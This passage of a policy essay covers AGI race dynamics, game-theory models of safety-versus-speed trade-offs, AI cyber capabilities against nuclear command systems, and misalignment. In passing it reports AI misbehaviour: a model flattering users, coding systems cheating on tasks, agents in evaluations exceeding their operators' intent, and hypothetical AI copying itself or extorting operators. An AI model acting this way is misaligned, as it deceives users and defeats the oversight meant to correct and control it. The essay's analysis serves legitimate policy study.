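
If the report is true and the laboratory is losing control of its system, even the country's allies have reason for alarm, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. MAIM has a clear advantage in this case because sabotage might stop the system, whereas Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium would leave other countries to defend themselves against it. But sabotage would achieve little if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

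### Whether the transition is sudden or gradual

Much of the disagreement between these designs stems from different expectations about how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. He thinks subjects such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. It also takes time to test discoveries and build factories for new goods. He therefore sees no single moment at which one state could impose its will on the others. He says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

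Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States and China are only months apart today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a recursion could still produce a sudden leap, and they argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

The evidence does not settle the question. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but is less sure how much this will accelerate AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate also gives reason for doubt, since it suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. A RAND study compares two views of an early lead. In one, rivals erode it by investing and imitating, and in the other, AGI could let the leader entrench itself permanently. The study notes that the two sides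 often rely on competing intuitions.

A commentary from the Lowy Institute assumes an extreme version of the sudden transition, in which the winner's advantage lasts almost forever. It concludes that deterrence would fail because each government would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first. But an uncontrolled system could also destroy the country that launched it, so launching first makes sense only if leaders think defeat would be about as bad as extinction.

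Research could speed up within weeks even if the weapons it produced still took years to build. Mazarr's points about testing and factories apply to the weapons and do not show that the research will be slow. A thousand small steps can still amount to a leap if AI systems take them quickly. Uneven progress makes all-round dominance less likely, but a breakthrough in just one field, such as finding submarines, could threaten a nuclear force.

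MAIM suits a fairly narrow range of speeds. If a recursion took days, no rival could respond in time, and if the resulting advantage took decades to build, rivals could catch up without attacking anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years falls between the two. Rideout can work with very fast research as long as new weapons arrive slowly enough for others to counter them. Resilient Equilibrium needs the research to be gradual as well, since governments trying to stay level need time to notice they are falling behind.

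## Arms-race stability and formal models of a race to AGI

A race in which each government tries to stay slightly ahead of the other is a failure of arms-race stability. Such failures are harder to recognize in AI than in missiles, because a country may double its data centres just to sell more software, whereas doubling a missile force is nearly always a response to another country.

A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models the nuclear arms race as a simple prisoner's dilemma. Building weapons costs 1 point, and a country that builds them alone takes 2 from its rival, for a net gain of 1. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses 1. If neither builds, both get 0. Each country does better by building, whether or not its rival builds, yet both are better off if neither builds than if both do.

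Suppose building also brings 3 points of civilian benefits, as AI might. If both countries build, each now gets 2 points, compared with 0 if neither does. Building is still each country's best choice, but it no longer leaves them worse off, so they have no reason to want a treaty against it. Rapid growth in AI is therefore poor evidence of arms-race instability. Better evidence would be something a country does only because of its rival, such as starting a training run before finishing its safety tests.

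*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that the civilian benefits could reach $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. It also cites evidence that the United States may be concentrating on frontier models and China on spreading them through its economy, so the two countries may not be building the same thing.

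AI also has no equivalent of a missile count because much of the progress is in datasets, private code and private computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Two of the main formal models of the race avoid this problem by focusing on how much safety developers give up to go faster.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

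The ceiling on capability determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If the ceiling is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, while capabilities can differ by as much as ten. If it is 0.5, any team can overtake the most capable one by doing the same.

The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

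In this model, lower enmity and a higher ceiling always reduce the risk. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and neither of two teams knows any team's capability, including its own. At an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Five teams with an enmity of 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.2, raising the chance of disaster to 80%.

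More teams usually mean more danger, but they can mean less when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. At an enmity of 0.5 and a capability ceiling of 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. If the ceiling is only 1, the chance rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

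The most surprising result is that teams can be safer when they know less about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.

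Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the race would be safer if teams merged, shared discoveries or agreed on common aims, and if research were steered towards methods in which risk-taking gains little. But in their model, teams cannot make binding agreements, and every precaution slows a team down. Teams also cannot decide how much to invest, an omission that Abraham and colleagues criticize.

### How fear of catastrophe can make restraint stable

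The RAND model has two identical countries. Each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by diverting resources from reducing risk. One country is certain to build AGI first and gets A, while the other can still adopt the technology and gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

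Suppose two rival countries each choose whether to accelerate or hold back. Being first is worth 100 points, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a 25% chance of being first. The table shows one country's expected score at two levels of perceived risk.

| Perceived cost (c) | The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
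| 10 | Hold back | 60 | 30 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 70 | 50 |
| 30 | Hold back | 60 | 10 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back. At a cost of 30, the game becomes the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In this game, restraint is stable if each side expects it of the other.

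The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the cost of the risk rises above 20 points. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and being first is worth 80 points more than being second, so accelerating alone gains 20 points before the risk is counted. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if it is greater than the cost c and a stag hunt if it is less.

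Holding back in a stag hunt still takes some trust. At a cost of 30, a government should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two in three. At a cost of 60, the threshold falls to one in three. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. On RAND's assumptions, this is true only if both states think the risk is high and trust each other enough.

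Governments could also make restraint stable without becoming more afraid. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to make second place worth 70 points, accelerating alone would gain only 7.5, less than even the smaller loss of 10. In *Who's Driving?* (2025), Robin Young argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part. If such work added 15 points when both countries held back, each would get 75, more than the 70 from accelerating alone.

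Mutual acceleration also remains stable in this model, however great the harm. A country whose rival accelerates will suffer that harm anyway, so accelerating too at least improves its own chance of being first. The Lowy Institute commentary calls this the "suicide region", where the risk of catastrophe becomes a "cost of doing business".

This result depends on assuming that one reckless project is as dangerous as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game. Suppose one accelerating country causes a harm of 30 and two cause a harm of 60. A country whose rival accelerates then gets a payoff of 0 by accelerating too and 10 by holding back, so it should hold back whatever the rival does.

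But if one accelerating country creates a cost of 10 and two create a cost of 40, the game becomes chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Accelerating alone is worth 70, but if both accelerate they get only 20 each, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate regardless does best to give way and take 30. Each government would then want to convince the other early on that it will not slow down.

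In this model, the two countries also agree on the risk. If Beijing thought the cost c was 30 and Washington thought it was 10, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and accelerate too. Convincing one government of the danger is not enough to prevent a race, so rivals have a reason to discuss how dangerous they think AGI is before they discuss limits on it. They could not use the model to settle who is right, because nobody knows how to measure c.

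### Restraint as AGI gets closer

Governments can change course as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds, which ends when one country builds AGI. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, players can cooperate because each can punish the other's cheating in a later round, but a race to AGI may end before they get the chance.

This example uses the case in the table where the cost is 10. Both countries hold back until one cheats, and then both accelerate for good. For simplicity, the example ignores the money they make along the way. Cheating improves a country's chance of being first only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. If there is a 10% chance of AGI arriving in the round when one country cheats, that country can expect 52 points, compared with 60 for keeping the agreement. If the chance is 60%, it can expect 62,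 and the agreement fails.

In effect, a round lasts as long as it takes to notice cheating and respond, so an agreement that inspectors could check every month might survive where one that took two years to check would fail.

Income earned before AGI arrives makes restraint easier to sustain if two countries that both hold back earn more each year than two that both race. It makes restraint harder to sustain if a country that races alone earns much more than one that doesn't, which seems likely when customers want the best model.

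RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds the possibility of secret cheating. In its model, each government first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry and then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but only the chance of getting caught deters a state that cheats to reach AGI first. That deterrent weakens as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains for punishment.

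At that point, only consequences after AGI arrives, such as losing a promised share of the benefits, could still deter cheating. RAND advises governments to prepare such measures early, while they can still enforce them by punishing cheating. This timing is awkward for diplomats because an agreement is easiest to enforce when AGI seems distant and few leaders feel they need one.

### When each side sabotages the other

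*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a race between the United States and China in which sabotage is an option. If they play only once, both countries choose sabotage, even though mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

The logic is that of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries that leave each other alone get 10 points each, and two that sabotage each other get 5 each. A country that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 12, because it gains relative power, and the rival gets 2. Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will rarely be carried out, but in this game both countries carry it out and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a warning about MAIM but doesn't refute it, because a game played once cannot include a threat that depends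 on what the rival does first.

Root finds that "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes each make the competition worse. A breakthrough that suddenly produced decisive weapons could, for example, raise the lone saboteur's payoff from 12 points to 50 and lower the victim's from 2 to −50, which would make cooperating a much bigger gamble. Pre-emption adds a reason to act quickly, since a country that waits may lose its chance to respond.

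The finding on repetition seems to contradict Abraham and her co-authors, who show that repeated play can support restraint, but both can be right. Repetition helps when a country that cheats expects lasting punishment. It may do harm when an early lead carries over into later rounds, because the country that falls behind becomes less and less able to punish the leader.

Root's last version adds risks that accumulate during the race, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Like a higher c in the RAND model, they make winning less attractive, because the race itself endangers both countries.

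### Whether speed is the danger or the remedy

In the RAND model, acceleration is dangerous by assumption and the slower pace carries no comparable risk. Kreps disagrees, because she thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI could itself lead to war. Suppose that risk lowers each country's payoff by 15 points when both go slowly, and a fast race lowers it by only 10. Each country would then get 45 if both held back and 50 if both raced, so a race would be better for both.

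Kreps draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. States that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones tend to assume the worst. She cites the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba with little knowledge of each other's capabilities and intentions.

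Kreps also thinks AGI could help leaders avoid such crises by forecasting, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its economy. Governments could each run their own system and agree on common methods for testing it, without giving each other access. She admits that such systems could spread the same mistaken assumptions to everyone who relied on them.

Her historical comparison is only partly reassuring. Korea, Cuba and the later Berlin crisis all came after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested the bomb, so getting the bomb did not end the uncertainty. Getting AGI might not end uncertainty either, because governments would still have to guess how their rivals meant to use it.

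Miles Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem because it leads developers to cut corners. He observes that in 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks with a new model before its release, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. He argues that better testing methods could explain only some of this change, because companies still release models with known or easily discovered faults, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users, and coding systems that cheated on the problems people gave them.

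These are fairly minor commercial failures, and governments might be more careful with a system they thought could threaten the state. Brundage has better evidence in the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which in 2025 each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. This closely resembles the process Armstrong et al. describe, in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the rest.

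Much of the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage is about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, in which case going faster might shorten the period of mutual suspicion by a decade or more. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do, and going faster would shorten it only a little while leaving less time for testing.

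One can also accept Kreps's diagnosis without her remedy. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger says that the transition to AGI leaves plenty of room for misunderstanding because countries act on expectations about the future. He and Karl Mueller therefore propose resilience rather than speed.

### What rivals would learn from transparency

Kreps wants the race to be visible as well as fast. She assumes the main governments and companies can see enough of each other's benchmark results, training runs and computing resources to track their rivals' progress. But most of this information is about capability, and in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, such information can make the race more dangerous.

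Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a capability ceiling of 2. A team with a capability of 1.6 that knows nothing about its rival chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance that it causes a disaster. If both teams' capabilities then become public and the rival's is 1.5, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the rival's is 0.6, the leader takes full precautions. Transparency therefore makes a leader more cautious when its lead is large but less cautious when its lead is small. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the United States and China are only months apart, which suggests that transparency is more likely to reduce caution.

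Secrecy would not make the race safe, however. The safest case in the model requires teams to be ignorant even of their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI, but a government cannot create that ignorance by hiding its work from a rival. In practice, the choice is between each team knowing only its own capability and every team knowing the capabilities of all. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.5, publishing capabilities reduces the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%. Whether disclosure helps depends on how hostile the rivals are and how much they can gain by taking risks.

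The model also leaves out the danger that worries Kreps most, because no team can attack another or misjudge what another intends. Its only disaster is an accident caused by the winner. The same disclosure could make war less likely and an accident more likely, and neither argument shows which effect would be larger.

The effect of disclosure depends on what governments reveal. In Armstrong's model, teams learn about one another's capability, whereas in the repeated RAND game countries need to know whether their rivals are holding back. A government could show that it had completed agreed safety tests or kept within a limit on training without publishing how well its models performed, although evidence about the size of a training run would still give some idea of what the model can do.

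Kreps accepts that transparency can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses its progress is worse off if its rival hides its own. The volume's editors ask whether competitive pressure will make openness less likely. If it does, governments that follow Kreps's advice to go faster may end up in a fast and secret race, with the corner-cutting Brundage fears and without the clarity Kreps wants.

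Brundage also supports some openness, including advance notice of major new AI models, but he would combine it with common safety standards and independent checks. The formal race models give some support to that combination. If two close rivals exchanged only benchmark scores, each would learn how little time it had for precautions. If they also agreed on minimum precautions and could verify each other's compliance, learning that the other was close behind would give them less reason to skimp on safety.

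## Frontier AI cyber capabilities and nuclear command and control

Frontier AI could disturb the nuclear balance even if no one wins a race to AGI. The most direct link between general-purpose models and nuclear stability is cyber capability. Some existing models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, and nuclear forces depend on such networks for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

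### What NC3 does and how it fails

In a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, satellites and radars warn of an attack, secure links let leaders confer and decide, and transmitters carry their orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews. The US Air Force has about 70% of the Defense Department's NC3 systems and counts 62 components in that share, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Air Force Needs to Focus Sustainment of Nuclear Command*.

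A fault in the warning system can hide a real attack or produce a false alarm, like the one Stanislav Petrov received in 1983. Leaders may decide too late if the links between them fail, and crews with working weapons will receive no orders if transmission fails. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, points out that weaknesses in command and control undermine an assumption in much of the literature on nuclear strategy that a secure second-strike capability is easy to obtain.

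Hackers could cause any of these faults and hide what they had done. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) notes that a state generally knows when someone has destroyed its sensors, whereas well-designed malware can make a loss of data look like a malfunction or feed leaders false information. Stuxnet, malware that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings.

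Acton doubts that an attacker could permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command. All nuclear-armed states probably run several overlapping systems, and given enough time they could find ways to use their weapons without electronics. He thinks a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". Even a pause could help the attacker by giving it more time to destroy the rival's missiles and making the retaliation less coherent.

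### Why suspicion is enough

Fear of an attack on NC3 can make a crisis worse, even if the attack fails or never happens. A government that expects to lose contact with its nuclear forces has a reason to act while its orders still get through. Acton thinks such a government would be more likely to use nuclear weapons in a limited way, to frighten its opponent into backing down, than to attempt a disarming strike. It might also issue threats or disperse its mobile missiles, which would make nuclear use more likely later.

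Nuclear powers have good reasons to spy on each other's NC3, including a purely defensive one, to check that the other side is not preparing to launch. But a spy and a saboteur may break in the same way. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of escalation in a US-China crisis, explains that the network's operator often cannot tell them apart. Acton adds that finding an intruder is alarming even if the intruder is plainly a spy. The operator then knows that some of the network's defences have failed, whereas an officer who camouflages a missile launcher usually doesn't know whether satellites have detected it.

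Officials may also misidentify the intruder. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had hacked military networks and assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Investigators need time to trace an intrusion, and leaders in a crisis may act before they finish.

An advance in AI could make a crisis more dangerous before anyone uses it against a nuclear network, because leaders who believe a rival has better hacking tools are more likely to mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. Suppose a warning system fails during a crisis. Officers know that ordinary faults cause such a failure on 2% of days, and they think an attack by the rival would cause one 50% of the time. If they had put the chance of an attack that day at 1% before the failure, they should now put it at about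 20%. If they had started from 5% because they knew the rival had a much better hacking tool, they should now put it at about 57%, even though the rival has done nothing in either case.

Fear of hacking can also change how states run their nuclear forces in peacetime. They might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized launches, in case hackers use the locks to block an authorized one, or let more junior officers launch if communications fail. Rendall and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems, and both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

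Some of the states concerned already worry about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Acton cites Tong Zhao and Li Bin, who found that Chinese analysts were acutely aware of the danger of hackers getting into China's systems. Russian specialists disagree about the risk. Three wrote that Russia's command systems were isolated and probably not vulnerable, while Sergey Rogov considered cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces.

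### Entanglement with conventional forces

Hackers can alarm a nuclear power without aiming at its nuclear forces. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) examines command and intelligence systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles heading for the United States but also detect conventional missiles fired in a regional war. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes how Russia might attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get past defences in Europe. The attack would look to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

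Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", and it can happen even to a state that does not fear losing its whole arsenal. The United States, for example, is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack, but its 2018 nuclear policy explicitly raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems.

Malware could also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, and these could link the two networks. Military planners can often estimate the chance that a bomb will miss and hit a neighbouring building, but it is much harder for them to predict where malware will spread, because they rarely have a complete picture of the target network and usually cannot test the malware on it.

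An AI agent that chose its own steps during an attack would be even harder to predict. In several evaluations in 2026, agents took actions their operators had not intended, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Official American assessments

The US government studies the cyber risk to its own NC3 every year but publishes almost none of its findings. Federal law requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess whether the system could keep operating through a cyberattack from Russia, China or another potential threat. Each must also state how confident they are that the nuclear deterrent would still work against a top-tier attacker. Every quarter, senior Pentagon officials must brief Congress on any intrusion or anomaly in NC3, or report that there was none. The briefings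 also cover intrusions into contractors' networks that may have exposed information about the system's design.

In a law that took effect in January 2021 (GovInfo), Congress required the Pentagon to submit a schedule and a resourcing plan for carrying out the first assessment's recommendations. When Breaking Defense asked about lawmakers' concerns, spokespeople for the Senate Armed Services Committee and Strategic Command declined to comment. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened an audit of efforts to reduce cyber risks to high-risk NC3 systems. The *Project Announcement* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026) for the audit contains no findings.

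More is public about the weapons themselves than about NC3. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that malicious actors could hack or corrupt the digital systems that are increasingly part of nuclear weapons. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that officials told the GAO that current weapons contain little information technology at risk because they are old, but that weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. If NC3 is changing in the same way, it will lose some of the protection its age provides just as AI models get better at hacking.

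### What the models can do

AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

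AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so the improvement from three to six could be partly luck. But the later version also solved a second range, built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that range before.

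AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the tasks would become nearly three times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI could not tell whether this was the start of an even faster trend. Its estimates for long tasks depend on only six examples. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, so its results understate what the models can do.

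In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserved this level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

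Independent evidence followed on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time it was used for a test.

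AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, so the results concern what a government, developer or thief could do with an unrestricted model, but ordinary customers could do much less.

### From a test range to a nuclear network

Even the hardest of these ranges differs greatly from NC3. Zero Energy had automated protection but no staff watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

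Parts of NC3 are old or isolated from other networks, and most of the details are secret. A model has probably learned a lot about ordinary office software from public sources, but very little about the equipment in a missile control centre. However, Zero Energy used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a company, and in that respect it may resemble a military network more than a commercial one.

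A model can also fail on a cyber range without consequences, whereas one failed attempt against NC3 could alert the victim and cause the crisis that the attacker hoped to win. Success would require defeating several systems at once, because the victim needs only one working channel to order retaliation. A model with an independent 60% chance of disabling each of three channels would have only a 22% chance of disabling all three, although channels that share software might fail together.

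The test results are therefore weak evidence that AI could disarm a nuclear power, because an attacker who wants to prevent retaliation must be nearly certain of success. They are better evidence that AI could alarm a nuclear power, since a single detected intrusion may be enough to do so.

James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers a much stronger attacker. An imagined questioner asks what would happen if AGI could take control of another country's NC3, and Fearon answers that the country should rigorously "air gap" its systems (physically separate them from other networks). The questioner then raises the one case Fearon has no answer for, in which AGI gets around the air gap by brainwashing or extorting the people who run the system, or even the country's leaders.

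This exchange moves too quickly from a secure network to an AI that controls people's minds. An air gap protects some parts of NC3 better than others. Warning systems, for example, have to receive data from distant satellites and radars. The three Russian experts who thought their country's command systems were safe made an exception for the radio links to satellites. Acton also points out that perfect isolation is hard to achieve and that flaws can enter components through the supply chain before they are installed.

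People can be compromised without being brainwashed. Intelligence services have long bribed, blackmailed and deceived technicians, and an AI that could convincingly impersonate a colleague would help them do more of it. Governments already use defences such as vetting staff and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. These may need strengthening, but the problem is much more manageable than mind control would be.

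### Defenders have the same models

A network's owner can use the same models as an attacker to find flaws in it. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in discovering vulnerabilities with recent models. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is already bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity but gives nuclear operations a lower priority than other uses of AI.

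Defenders have some advantages. They can show a model the system's design and source code, let it attack a copy hundreds of times and then fix the flaws it finds. An attacker has to work from incomplete intelligence and may get only one try. If defenders fixed flaws quickly enough, better models on both sides could leave NC3 safer than it is today.

Nuclear networks may be slow to benefit from models that find software flaws. Haigh advises organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take old systems offline if they cannot scan, patch or monitor them. A commander can hardly switch off an early-warning radar because its software is out of date, and engineers would want to test any change to launch equipment thoroughly. This could leave a dangerous period between models finding flaws and engineers repairing them. Giving a model access to a live nuclear network would also create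 a new risk, since Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models. Testing on a separate copy of the network would avoid much of that risk.

Each government also has reason to want its rival's command systems to be secure, because McNamara's argument for invulnerable Soviet missiles applies equally to Russian and Chinese command systems today. Repairing a network, unlike building missile defences, does not weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, so governments can strengthen NC3 on their own without provoking an arms race. However, an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in a rival's system will be tempted to keep it secret for later use.

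### What talks could cover

Acton suggested in 2020 that states could agree not to launch cyber operations, including espionage, against each other's nuclear forces and command systems. Inspectors could not verify such a pledge, but states might still be able to enforce it by scanning their own networks and responding in kind if they found an intruder. A 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property for commercial gain offers some encouragement, because US officials reported in 2018 that Chinese cyber activity had fallen.

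The hardest part would be deciding which systems the pledge protects. If it covered satellites that serve both nuclear and conventional missions, each side would have to give up valuable targets in a conventional war. If it left them out, it would omit the systems most likely to cause misinterpreted warning. The pledge would also deprive both sides of some intelligence about whether the other was preparing to launch. Acton proposes a more modest step, in which states would assure each other that only a head of state or government can approve a cyber operation against these systems.

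In September 2026, two experts from a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University made narrower proposals, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a red line against autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Neither government had officially endorsed these ideas. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not rule out attacks on the systems that transmit those decisions.

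Sisson's and Jiang's rules would reduce the danger of an AI agent exceeding its instructions, but they would still allow an attack on NC3 that an officer had ordered. The victim would be just as alarmed, and could not tell whether a person or an AI had made the decision. Acton's broader pledge would do more for crisis stability. Because it would apply equally to a human hacker and a model, negotiators would not have to define AI or autonomy. The narrower rules would be easier to accept because each side would give up less.

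Governments could also notify each other of intrusions. A state that found malware in its NC3 could ask its rival for an explanation, but asking would reveal what it had detected, and it might not believe the answer. Notification would be more useful if a government learned that its own AI agent had entered the rival's network, because it could give a warning before the rival discovered the intrusion. In a nuclear crisis, that warning would have to arrive far sooner than the 72-hour deadline that GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) recommends for companies to report serious AI incidents. Washington and Beijing could try to use the AI-incident channel announced in September 2026 to send such warnings.

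Limiting who may use the most capable models would mainly address intrusions by third parties. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep these models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. A successful run costs $168, which would not stop a modern equivalent of the teenagers of 1998, so much depends on whether they can get a model without safeguards. But such limits would leave both governments free to use the models against each other, and would not reassure Chinese planners who fear American hackers. The limits would also depend on the companies that build and store the models, whereas governments could carry out a pledge not to target NC3 by giving orders to their own military and intelligence services.

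## Misalignment as a hazard shared by all states

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A government can order its hackers to stay out of a rival's command systems, but the order does little good if its AI agents enter them anyway. If people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, they have lost control of it. Every country has reason to fear this wherever it happens, so it is not obvious that misalignment belongs in talks about what rivals might do to each other.

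### Threats and shared hazards

Strategic stability is about threats such as a missile force, which is dangerous because a government might decide to use it. Deterrence gives that government a reason not to. A shared hazard such as misalignment harms whoever causes it as well as everyone else. The prospect of retaliation cannot deter an accident, because nobody chooses to have one, and a misaligned system may be indifferent to what happens to the country that built it. Mazarr includes loss of control among the dangers that attacks on a rival's AI industry could not remedy. A threat of sabotage could deter a government from starting a risky project, but it does little to prevent an accident once the project is under way.

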